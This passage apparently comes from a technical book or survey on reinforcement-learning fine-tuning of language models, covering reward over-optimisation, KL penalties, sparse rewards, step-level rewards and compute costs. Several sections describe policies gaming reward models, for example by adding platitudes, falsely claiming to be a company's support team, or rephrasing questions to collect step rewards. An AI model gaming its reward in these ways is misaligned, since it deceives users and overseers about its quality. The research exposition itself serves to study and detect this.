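We can't tell from the two curves which method over-optimises more at a given KL, because PPO uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same improvement. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good scale for comparing runs of the same method, but not for comparing different methods.

KL measures every change in the policy's output, whether or not it affects the reward. Suppose a policy uses British and American spelling equally often, and training makes it always use British spelling. This adds 0.69 nats of KL without changing the score. Choosing the best of four answers adds a similar amount, at most 0.64 nats, but raises the average score by about one standard deviation if scores are normally distributed.

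Best-of-$n$ wastes little KL on such changes because it only reweights answers that the starting policy already produces. PPO builds each update on the last, and side effects carry over from one update to the next. Gao and colleagues found that PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty.

The proxy score is a better common scale, since both methods optimise it. On this scale the two gold-score curves looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger increase in the proxy score to match best-of-$n$ on the gold score, but its gold score reached a higher peak.

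### What the KL penalty buys

In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, adding a KL penalty to the reward did little to prevent over-optimisation. At a given KL from the starting policy, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score than runs without one but the same gold score, so the gap between the two scores was wider. The penalty affected quality only by making the policy settle at a smaller KL, which a developer could also achieve by stopping an unpenalised run earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to other settings.

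Early stopping is still useful, especially for a team with no gold score to show when to stop. The penalty also protects qualities that a reward model may not score. When Mukobi and colleagues ran SuperHF from the raw model, training without a penalty produced the highest reward, but the model gave nearly the same reply to different prompts. A penalty coefficient of 0.35 kept the replies almost as varied as the original model's and reduced the reward only slightly. *Llama 2* reports that the penalty made Meta's PPO stage more stable and reduced reward gaming, with coefficients of only 0.005 to 0.01.

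The KL penalty can also interfere with selection. When Ahmadian and colleagues raised the KL coefficient to 0.25 and above, RAFT had a lower final reward than RLOO and also ended further from the reference model. At 0.1, the two ended equally far from it. In RAFT, the penalty affects only which answer ranks first, and fine-tuning then raises that answer's probability without scaling down the update to account for the penalty. In RLOO, the penalty affects the size and sign of every update.

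### Does PPO withstand a faulty reward model better?

There is only weak evidence that PPO is less affected by a reward model's errors than plain iterative fine-tuning is. It might be expected to be, because it uses clipping and a KL penalty to limit how far the policy drifts, and plain iterative fine-tuning uses neither.

Gao and colleagues found that PPO's gold score peaked higher than that of best-of-$n$. They ran PPO with clipping but mostly without a KL penalty, and they suspect that its limit on how much the policy changes from one version to the next also slows the total drift. The *AlpacaFarm* results also favour PPO, since crowdworkers preferred its answers to those of expert iteration.

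Clipping limits how far each batch moves the policy from a recent version, but over a long run these small steps can add up to any distance. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average in their runs, and that removing it did no harm. In Mukobi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 marked down both PPO models and rated one of the two SuperHF models highest.

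Iterative fine-tuning also limits how much the reward model can skew the choice of answers, at least within a round, while PPO has no such limit. However badly the reward model errs, choosing one of 16 answers can't multiply any answer's probability by more than 16, and the KL of the selected answers from the policy stays below 1.84 nats. An absurd answer that the policy writes once in a million attempts would appear at most 16 times in a million among the selected answers.

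Repeated rounds remove the limit. Three perfectly fitted rounds at $n=16$ would imitate the best of 4,096 and allow a KL of up to 7.3 nats. The absurd answer could then appear about once in 250. Real rounds fall short of this, but a method with many short rounds, such as SuperHF, can drift as freely as PPO. When Dubois and colleagues optimised harder against a reward model fitted to human preferences, win rates rose and then fell for PPO, best-of-$n$ and expert iteration.

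So the number of rounds and the stopping point matter more for over-optimisation than the choice between PPO and fine-tuning. Updating the reward model also matters. Over five versions of Llama 2, Meta's team saw no divergence between their reward models and a more general one, and suggested that the repeated updates might be why. New preference labels on the latest policy's answers correct the reward model's errors on the kinds of answers where further training would otherwise exploit them.

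### How much preference data a KL budget needs

More preference data lets a policy move further before its quality falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much further. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ preference comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the average gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy is at most about

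$$\Delta\lesssim\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound has two parts because the gain can be limited by either how far the policy can move or how many comparisons there are. A policy that can move only $K$ nats from its start can put only limited probability on the best answers, which gives the $\sqrt{2K}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give the policy no information about any others. The best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, so even a perfect choice among the answers in the data gives a limited gain. Noisy labels don't change the form of the bound.

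The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. If the policy moves further than that, it changes in ways that the reward model's training data gives no basis for scoring.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction in a larger version of the gold-model experiment. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 labels on answers from a 4-billion-parameter policy, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy they found the $n$, up to 8,192, at which best-of-$n$ gave the highest gold score. With noiseless labels, these peaks followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.99. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted far worse. Plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is less certain than the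 finding that growth is slow.

Replacing best-of-$n$ with an idealised form of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, which reweights sampled answers by the exponential of their proxy score (the closed-form optimum from the first section), made almost no difference to these results. Neither method trained a policy. This suggests that the targets of selection and of reinforcement learning are about equally vulnerable to a faulty reward model, and that the large difference in KL between best-of-$n$ and PPO comes from how PPO reaches its target.

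### Pessimistic reward models

Instead of restraining the policy, a developer can make the reward model cautious. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called PET. It starts from an ordinary reward model $r$ and fine-tunes it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{best of }n)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{reference answer})\big]+c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r)$$

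At each step, the policy samples $n$ answers and the current reward model selects the one it scores highest. The first two terms lower that answer's score relative to the score of an answer from a reference policy. The last term, with weight $c$, is the usual loss on the human preference data. If the data support the high score, lowering it makes the reward model predict human preferences less accurately, which increases the last term and limits the decrease. A high score that the data don't support falls, because lowering it doesn't increase this loss.

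On TL;DR summaries, best-of-$n$ sampling won 32.0% of comparisons against the human-written summaries with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. Ahmadian and colleagues report win rates of 67% to 78% on the same dataset, but win rates from different experiments aren't directly comparable.

Xu and colleagues then used the pessimistic reward model with PPO and no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the data, as measured by KL, but still performed about as well as or better than DPO and two more recent methods on summaries. On IMDB film reviews, where the true reward is known and no judge is needed, it scored significantly higher than the other methods. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that KL distance alone is a poor measure of the risk of over-optimisation. A policy can safely move far from the data if the reward model doesn't overrate the policy's outputs.

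The result for best-of-$n$ should carry over to iterative fine-tuning, which trains on the same kind of selected answers, but it does not test iterative fine-tuning directly. Over several rounds, the policy starts to write answers unlike those PET used to make the reward model's scores more conservative, so PET might need repeating.

### Detecting over-optimisation in a run

Over-optimisation can't be detected from the training reward, which keeps rising. Lambert describes the usual case as a run that looks healthy while scores on other evaluations peak and then decline. Detecting the peak requires a measurement that the policy isn't being trained on.

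The easiest such measurement is the score from a second reward model, which can be run on every saved version of the policy. The second model has to make different mistakes from the first, and splitting one dataset between them may not achieve this. Mukobi and colleagues split theirs so that the test reward model saw none of the training reward model's prompts. The two still scored answers very similarly, and neither set of scores showed the decline that GPT-4 found in three of the trained language models. Meta's check on Llama 2 had a better design, with a second reward model trained on several public preference datasets. Using a different base model as well would make the second reward model more independent. It is mildly reassuring if the two scores rise together, but if they diverge, the answers themselves need to be checked.

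Human comparisons remain the strongest check. They are most useful at regular intervals of $d$, the square root of the KL, because Gao and colleagues' curves bend on that scale. In an unpenalised PPO run, KL grows with the square of the number of steps, so policies saved at a fixed step interval are spaced roughly evenly in $d$. Iterative fine-tuning doesn't normally involve calculating the KL, so it has to be estimated from sampled answers after each round.

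At each interval, raters compare answers from the saved policy with answers from the starting policy, on the same prompts and without knowing which is which. The number of prompts determines how small a decline the comparison can detect. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points with 200 prompts and 1.8 points with 800, so 200 prompts would be too few to detect a drop of three or four points after the peak.

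Language models are cheaper judges than people, but over-optimisation can go unnoticed if an unusually consistent model both judges the outputs and supplies the training preferences. When Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt for both, the win rate never fell, and best-of-1,024 scored much higher than PPO. With crowdworkers' preferences, the win rate clearly declined and PPO ranked higher. Simulated annotators reproduced the decline only when they disagreed with one another or had some of their labels flipped at random, probably because inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. Consistent labels were still better for training a policy. PPO won 50% of human-judged comparisons when trained on them, and 43% when trained on the deliberately noisy labels.

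Average answer length is easy to record and often changes before other measures do. A steady increase suggests that the reward model favours long answers, and a collapse in length, as in Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO run, is just as serious. Many judges also prefer long answers, so a win rate should be recalculated on pairs of similar length before it is trusted. Penalising length in training does not solve the problem. In the experiments with DPO and related methods, a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL, but over-optimisation remained and may have worsened.

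Some kinds of gaming don't change the length of answers. Lambert lists confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to score well. Mukobi and colleagues saw models add irrelevant platitudes to every answer, or claim to belong to a large technology company's support team. They measured this repetition by using METEOR, a text-overlap score from machine translation, to compare pairs of answers to different prompts. A rising average means that the policy is converging on a stock reply. Reading twenty or so of the highest-scoring answers at each interval will catch most of these habits and often show which one is raising the reward.

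## When rewards are sparse

If rewards are sparse because nearly every answer fails, training needs more samples or easier starting points. If they are sparse because the reward comes only at the end of a long answer, training needs better credit assignment.

### How often a group gives a signal

RLOO and GRPO learn from a prompt only when its group of $G$ answers contains both right and wrong ones. If the answers are independent and the pass rate is $p$, all of them are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

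$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

Iterative fine-tuning needs only one right answer among its $n$ samples, and the chance of that is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Pass rate | Mixed group, $G=8$ | Mixed group, $G=64$ | At least one success, $n=192$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.1 | 57% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% | 17% |

Fine-tuning's apparent advantage in the last column comes from its larger number of samples. On a hard prompt $p^G$ is negligible, so a GRPO group of 192 would be mixed just as often as fine-tuning's 192 samples would include a success. GRPO can also spread its samples over several visits to the prompt. On the easy and mixed sets in Chaudhry's comparison, it drew about 24 groups of eight per prompt, or about 192 samples, the same as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can train on a rare success for several passes. GRPO used each success once,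 but drew its later groups from a policy already trained on that success.

Five of Chaudhry's 100 mixed prompts still had no correct answer after 192 samples each. A prompt with a 1.5% pass rate would go unsolved only about 5% of the time, so most of the five probably had lower pass rates.

Training can succeed even when the average pass rate starts low. In an experiment from *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), GRPO with randomly chosen prompts raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on Countdown puzzles from 2.4% to 62.5%. At the start of such a run, most groups contain no successes, but the few groups with a success make later successes more likely.

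### Prompts the policy never solves

If every sampled answer to a prompt fails, none of these methods can learn from them how to solve it. Filtering keeps nothing, DPO has no pair to compare, and a group baseline gives every answer an advantage of zero. A critic doesn't help, because it learns from the same rewards. When those rewards are all zero, the correct value of every partial answer is zero, and so is every advantage. An untrained critic may still produce nonzero advantages, but these come from its prediction errors and don't point towards a solution.

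A critic can help when every answer in a group is wrong by chance. At $p=0.3$, this happens in 6% of groups of eight. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, whereas a critic that correctly predicts 0.3 gives each answer an advantage of −0.3.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested four methods on a task that their 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved: Dr. GRPO, VinePPO, step-level progress rewards, and an objective that rewards at least one success among several answers. The model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, to a given endpoint. Its success rate stayed at zero with all four methods, even though VinePPO and the progress rewards ran about five times as long as the others. On graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of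 about 20%, it learned the task with all four methods, and VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, describes the same failure in a run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. Drawing a few hundred samples before training will usually reveal the problem. If 300 answers all fail, the average pass rate is very probably below 1%.

### Choosing prompts and refilling batches

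With a 0-or-1 reward and a pass rate of $p$, the variance of the reward on a prompt is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$. Many recipes therefore choose prompts of medium difficulty. *Limite 1B* (2026) favours problems near a 50% pass rate, and *ZGCM-1* (2026) samples from the initial policy and removes problems that this policy already solves often.

Such pass rates become outdated as the policy improves. The method in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* predicts current difficulty by sharing information across prompts, and on Countdown it converged faster than choosing prompts at random. This is evidence that selecting prompts saves training time, but the evidence that it produces a better final policy is weaker, since curating prompts in advance did not improve Chaudhry's GRPO runs. A strict target of a 50% pass rate would also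 exclude most of the hard prompts, and most of GRPO's improvement in his experiment came on hard problems.

*Dynamic sampling* selects prompts during training. The program samples a group of answers for each prompt, discards groups that are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing until the batch is full. Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, added this to a 32-billion-parameter run after four other changes, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the five. Training took about as long overall as it did without dynamic sampling, because the longest answers already dominated the sampling time and the policy needed fewer updates.

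Uniform groups contribute nothing to the gradient, so discarding and replacing them leaves its average direction unchanged. The refilled batch gives a less noisy gradient, as a larger ordinary batch would. When only 35% of groups are mixed, the program draws about three for each one it keeps. The comparison in *DAPO* did not hold the number of samples constant, so some of the eight points may come from the extra sampling.

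Skipping a failed group for one update is much safer than removing its prompt permanently, because the policy may solve the prompt later. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) sampled 32 answers to each problem in the *DAPO* training set from a 4-billion-parameter model. More than half the problems got no right answer, so removing them permanently would discard most of the dataset.

At the other extreme, when a prompt has a pass rate of 97%, only 22% of groups of eight answers contain both passes and failures. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) recovers a signal from such prompts by starting answers from the opening of a failed attempt. The policy then trains from points where it is more likely to fail, without sampling hundreds of answers to find them.

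### Mixing easy and hard prompts

Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, asked whether a small training set should contain only easy problems or a mix of difficulties. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on generated problems about counting, graphs and movement on a grid. Ten other models provided the difficulty ratings. At least two-thirds of them had solved each problem in the easy sets, while the mixed sets had about a third of their problems from each of three difficulty levels. For each task, they used the same number of training steps for every set size. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

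| Task and training set | Before training | 100 prompts | 200 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Grid movement, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Grid movement, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

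On counting problems, training on 100 mixed prompts matched training on 500 easy ones, and the paper bases its claim of up to five times the sample efficiency on this result. The claim is fragile because Bauer and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and 200 easy prompts came within 4.2 points of 100 mixed ones. With 200 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. (The paper's text also gives 50.0% for the 100 mixed prompts, while its table gives 44.2%.) When Chaudhry repeated the counting comparison with three seeds, GRPO scored 4.4 points higher with mixed prompts than with easy ones, which was below his threshold of twice the variation between seeds. Easy prompts did better on harder problems from outside the training range.

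On graphs, the mixed sets did no better than the easy ones at any size. Larger graphs need longer answers, and 67–73% of the answers in the mixed runs contained no readable result, largely because they hit the 2,048-token limit. Raising that limit might have made more of the hard prompts useful.

Prakash and Buvanesh obtained a much clearer benefit. Dr. GRPO solved their ten-branch graphs once half of the training set consisted of graphs with five branches of five nodes. A policy trained only on those easier graphs already solved about 65% of the hard ones, so much of the success came from transfer. Other easy graphs did not help. When the easy graphs had two branches, the policy learned to explore only two branches before answering. When their branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the connection directly and never backtrack. In both cases it solved only the easy half of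 the training set.

Qu and colleagues found that mixing in easier problems could even be harmful. They trained on 256 problems that the policy almost never solved, either alone or together with 256 easier ones. The easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the share of hard problems solved at least once in 32 attempts then levelled off lower than it did when training on the hard problems alone. They attribute this to *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving performance on prompts that already earn rewards at the expense of those that don't.

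These results are compatible. Bauer and colleagues compared mixtures of easy and hard prompts against easy prompts alone, whereas Qu and colleagues compared them against hard prompts alone. The graph problems also all need the same search procedure, while competition problems may have little in common. Easier prompts are most likely to help when solving them takes the same skill as solving the hard ones.

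### Demonstrations and partial solutions

Fine-tuning on worked solutions before reinforcement learning can give the policy its first successes. If this raises a prompt's pass rate from 0.1% to 5%, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures rises from 0.8% to 34%. *Limite 1B* also used demonstrations later in training. When the reward stopped improving, it added two short rounds of supervised training on problems in the policy's weak areas, with solutions from larger models. It also included some of the policy's own solutions to limit drift.

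Qu and colleagues report that training a model to imitate expert solutions before reinforcement learning often limits how much the reinforcement learning can improve it. They also tried to make the policy explore more by rewarding randomness in its token choices or loosening the clipping limit. Both changes made its outputs more random without making many more of the hard problems solvable.

POPE instead puts the opening of a known solution in the prompt and instructs the policy to build on it. In the earlier example of a three-step problem where the policy gets each step right 10% of the time, the pass rate is 0.1% from the beginning, 1% after a correct first step and 10% after two. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes both correct and incorrect answers is then 0.8%, 8% and 57%. Reinforcement learning on the policy's own continuations makes the later steps more reliable, which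 also raises the chance of success without the hint.

Training includes the original prompts alongside the hinted ones, and the policy never trains on the text of the hint. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, skills learned with the hints carried over to the original problems. POPE solved 10% more of the hard training problems than standard reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. On competition benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy rose from 48% for the starting model to as much as 58%, though ordinary reinforcement learning would account for some of that gain. The method needs a reference solution for every hard problem, but only its opening has to be useful to the policy.

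### One reward for many steps

When success is common but the reward comes only at the end, the difficulty is noise. The true advantages of an answer's steps add up to the final reward minus the value at the prompt, and none of them is predictable from the steps before it. The variance of the reward therefore splits exactly among the steps:

$$p(1-p)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[A_t^2\big]$$

If 100 steps contribute equally to the reward, each accounts for 1% of its variance. When every step gets the same credit, the other 99% is noise in that step's update.

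A critic or continuations can remove much of this noise if their estimates change at the steps that affect the reward. A critic is useful when many answers pass through similar states, because it can learn to generalise across them, but it helps little if its predictions barely change within an answer. Continuations are more dependable for short answers and for tasks where the program can resume from any point.

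Both still depend on some successes. From a point where the value is 1%, nine continuations all fail 91% of the time. Taking nine continuations from each of ten points gives a 60% chance of at least one success if the value is 1% throughout, but only because that makes 90 attempts instead of nine. The benefit beyond extra attempts comes when an answer makes progress and then fails. If one step raises the value from 1% to 50%, continuations will usually show the increase even though the answer earned no reward.

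### Rewarding progress

A *step-level reward model*, often called a process reward model, is a network that scores each step of an answer. Early versions learned from human judgements of individual steps. Later ones learned to predict how often continuations from a step succeed, which makes them similar to a critic trained in advance. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that these automatically trained models had improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over rewards for the final result. Havrilla and colleagues' dense rewards also added little.

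There is one theoretical reason for the small gains. If the extra reward for a step is its advantage under the current policy, adding it to the final reward changes the size of the average gradient but not its direction. The extra reward can still reduce noise.

Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different policy, the *prover*. If $V^\mu$ is the prover's chance of finishing correctly and $t$ counts steps, the credit for a step is

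$$V(s_{t+1})+\alpha\big[V^\mu(s_{t+1})-V^\mu(s_t)\big]$$

The first term is the current policy's chance of success after the step, estimated by the final reward. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards a step that helps the prover, even if the final answer is wrong.

The prover's chance of success must differ between good and bad steps. A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere and a very weak one almost nowhere, so in both cases the difference is close to zero. One option is a prover that samples $K$ attempts from the policy at each point and keeps the best. It succeeds with probability $1-(1-V)^K$, where $V$ is the policy's own value at that point. With $K=4$, a step that raises the policy's value from 0.05 to 0.15 raises the prover's from 0.19 to 0.48, so the reward for progress is about 0.29 instead of 0.10. A step that raises the policy's value from 0.4 to 0.9 raises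 the prover's by only 0.13. This prover amplifies progress where success is rare, but if the policy never succeeds, the prover's value is also zero.

Setlur and colleagues trained networks to predict this progress and used them in reinforcement learning on MATH with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than seven points higher than when they used a learned score for only the final result, and training reached the same accuracy in about a fifth to a sixth of the iterations. The iteration count doesn't include the continuations needed to train the step-level model. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both policies, even though both soon surpassed it.

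The result has not carried over to every task. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that solved 65% and 85% of the hard graph problems and gave nonzero progress rewards to 50–60% of steps. The policy still never solved the task and often filled its answers with repeated characters. They suspect that the provers were too different from the policy, so steps that helped a prover didn't help the policy. Their implementation estimated progress from actual continuations, so errors from a trained step-level network can't explain the failure.

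The policy can also exploit step-level rewards. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step with a strong prover's chance of success, rather than the change in that chance, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. Rephrasing leaves the chance high, so each empty step earns a high reward. Such a step earns nothing if the reward is the change. Rewarding the change doesn't protect against a network that consistently overrates certain kinds of steps, and scoring every step gives the policy more opportunities to find such errors. Keeping the checker's final reward in the objective and tracking the number of steps per answer are sensible precautions.

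### Near-equal scores from a reward model

A learned reward model scores every answer, so rewards are never sparse in the way they are with a checker. But if the scores within a group are nearly equal, the policy still has little to learn from.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through *reward variance*, the variance of the scores among the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time a policy gradient needs to improve the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

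$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It also applies to checkers, whose reward variance is $p(1-p)$, so rare success and near-equal scores both slow training by lowering the reward variance.

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly, and so be perfectly accurate by the usual measure, while giving all likely answers almost the same score. Razin and colleagues built such a model by compressing the scores of a gold reward model without changing their order. They used RLOO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on this model and on each of five ordinary reward models that ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. All the models had the same overall score scale, but the compressed model's reward variance was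 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. The policy's gold score rose much more slowly in training with the perfectly accurate compressed model.

For roughly the first two passes through the data, training on one of the less accurate reward models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model directly. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner and could fall through over-optimisation, so a useful reward model needs accuracy as well as spread in the rewards it gives.

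Some optimisers are less sensitive to the spread. Best-of-$n$ selection uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, and the same should hold for fine-tuning on the selected answers. GRPO also enlarges small differences by dividing by the standard deviation. Two answers that score 0.50 and 0.52 get advantages of −1 and +1, as if they had scored 0 and 1. This helps if the difference of 0.02 reflects quality, but if it is mostly error, GRPO amplifies the error just as much.

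Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy to another. Public benchmark rankings therefore don't reliably predict which reward model will train a particular policy fastest. In their main experiment, training the reward model only on comparisons between the policy's own answers, rather than only on other models' answers, raised the variance from 0.31 to 0.63. Accuracy rose from 59% to 66% on the policy's answers but fell from 76% to 63% on other models' answers. This is usually better for reinforcement learning, since the reward model will mostly score the policy's answers.

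## What each method costs in memory, sampling and time

PPO can require four large models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard setup. It reports that recent reasoning systems often use GRPO largely because it removes the critic, which saves memory and simplifies large-scale sampling.

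### Memory

A parameter in training takes about eight times as much memory as a frozen one. With the Adam optimiser and the usual mix of number formats, a trained parameter needs 16 bytes: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy and eight for the two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter needs only the first two. For models with 7 billion parameters this gives:

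| Model | State | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Trained | 112 GB |
| Critic | Trained | 112 GB |
| Reference model | Frozen | 14 GB |
| Reward model | Frozen | 14 GB |

The total is 252 GB with a critic and 140 GB without. With 80 GB GPUs, adding the critic raises the minimum from two GPUs to four. Neither total includes activations, the intermediate results needed for the backward pass, which take more memory as answers get longer.

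Runs with a checker and no KL penalty need neither the frozen reward model nor the frozen reference model, so adding a full-sized critic doubles the total from 112 to 224 GB. A smaller critic needs much less memory. Liu and colleagues guided a 14-billion-parameter policy with two critics of 1.7 billion parameters each, which together would take about 54 GB, while a single critic the size of the policy would take 224 GB.

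The sampler also needs memory for a 14 GB copy of the policy and a *key-value cache*, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model doesn't compute them again. In a model with 32 layers and eight key-value heads of dimension 128, the cache takes 131 kB per token, or 2.1 GB for an answer of 16,384 tokens. A GPU with 60 GB free can therefore hold the caches for only 27 answers of that length.

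Iterative fine-tuning needs less memory at any one time because its stages don't have to overlap. It can sample a whole round of answers with the 14 GB copy and the cache, unload the policy, score the answers with a 14 GB reward model, and then load the 112 GB for training. Peak memory during training is the same as for fine-tuning on human-written examples. The stages can also run on different machines, since they exchange only a file of answers and a set of parameters. PPO can move idle models out of GPU memory too, but it has to do this at every update, perhaps hundreds of times, while iterative fine-tuning does it once per round. SuperHF loses most of this advantage because it takes only one gradient step per round.

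### Why sampling takes most of the time

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, estimate that generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time when they trained an agent to work in a computer terminal. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 64 of their 80 GPUs, also 80%, for sampling.

Training can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, but sampling must generate them one at a time, and each new token requires reading the whole model from memory. Suppose a GPU reads 3 terabytes per second and performs $10^{15}$ operations per second. For a 7-billion-parameter model, reading the 14 GB of parameters takes 4.7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.014 milliseconds. Generating an 8,000-token answer therefore takes at least 37 seconds, and the arithmetic units are idle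 for nearly all of that time.

Generating many answers together is more efficient because the GPUs read the parameters once per step for all of them. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated theoretical lower bounds on generation and training time for a 110-billion-parameter model. By their calculation, generating 32 sequences at once instead of one makes each step take 2.32 times as long, so the GPUs produce tokens almost 14 times as fast. Training on 32 times as many sequences takes 32 times as long, because training already keeps the arithmetic units busy.

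Adding answers to a batch stops increasing the speed of generation once reading the caches takes longer than reading the parameters, or once the caches no longer fit in memory. Batching also becomes less efficient as the shorter answers finish, because fewer sequences share each read of the parameters. By the end of a batch, most of the hardware can be idle while a few very long answers finish.

### Work per update

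We measure each method's arithmetic in units of one forward pass over one answer. Generating an answer takes about one unit, and training on it takes about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. The table assumes a checker, no KL penalty and one training pass.

| Method | Generation | Policy training | Critic training | Total per sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative fine-tuning, keeping 1 answer in 16 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
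| RLOO or GRPO | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| PPO | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| VinePPO, ten steps and $K=9$ | About 51 | 3 | 0 | About 54 |

A reward model or reference model adds one unit for each answer it processes. This also takes little time, because a frozen model can process the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. GRPO can save some training work by skipping groups whose rewards are all equal.

The totals aren't proportional to hours, because the same amount of arithmetic usually takes much longer in generation than in training. PPO's critic adds 75% to GRPO's arithmetic but far less to its running time if sampling takes 80% of that time. VinePPO's steps took only two to five times as long as PPO's in Kazemnejad and colleagues' runs. The time per sampled answer also depends on memory, which is why Havrilla and colleagues' expert iteration could sample about ten times as many answers as PPO in the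 same training time.

Iterative fine-tuning appears to use the least compute per sampled answer, but not per answer it trains on. If it keeps one answer in 16, each training example takes 16 units of compute to generate and three to train on. Making multiple passes over the kept answers spreads the generation compute over more training steps, but risks overfitting.

### Settings to tune and samples to synchronise

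A critic adds settings beyond those the policy needs. Wei and colleagues had to choose the critic's learning rate, the number of passes over each batch, the length and learning rate of its pretraining, the two values of $\lambda$, and what extra information to give it. They tried two learning rates and two numbers of passes, and took other settings from earlier recipes. GRPO adds few settings beyond the group size and whether to divide by the standard deviation.

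Iterative fine-tuning also has settings, including the number of candidates, the selection rule, the cap per prompt and the number of passes. But a team can inspect the kept answers before training on them, and can repeat the fine-tuning with different settings without sampling again. Changing a setting in PPO means sampling again, because the answers depend on the policy from earlier updates. That is one reason Mukobi and colleagues needed months to tune PPO.

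Online methods also have to coordinate sampling and training. In the simplest arrangement, the two take turns, and one group of GPUs is often idle while the other works. An asynchronous system lets the sampler continue with an older policy while the trainer works, which reduces idle time but makes the answers less on-policy.

Khatri and colleagues compared two asynchronous schedules on an 8-billion-parameter model. One sampled a large batch and then took several updates from it. The other, PipelineRL, sampled continuously and sent new parameters to the sampler after every update, so a long answer could begin under one version of the policy and end under another. The model learned more per GPU-hour with PipelineRL because less hardware sat idle, and its final accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. Letting the trainer get up to eight updates ahead of the sampler worked well.

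Even a sampler with the newest parameters may not match the trainer exactly, because the two usually run different software whose rounding errors give the same token slightly different probabilities. These errors directly affect PPO's probability ratio and are easy to mistake for a weakness of the optimiser. When Khatri and colleagues computed the final layer more precisely in both programs, the estimated ceiling on accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The fix made little difference to the same model under their finished recipe, ScaleRL, whose loss is less sensitive to such errors, but it did help a larger mixture-of-experts model.

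### Alignment and noise

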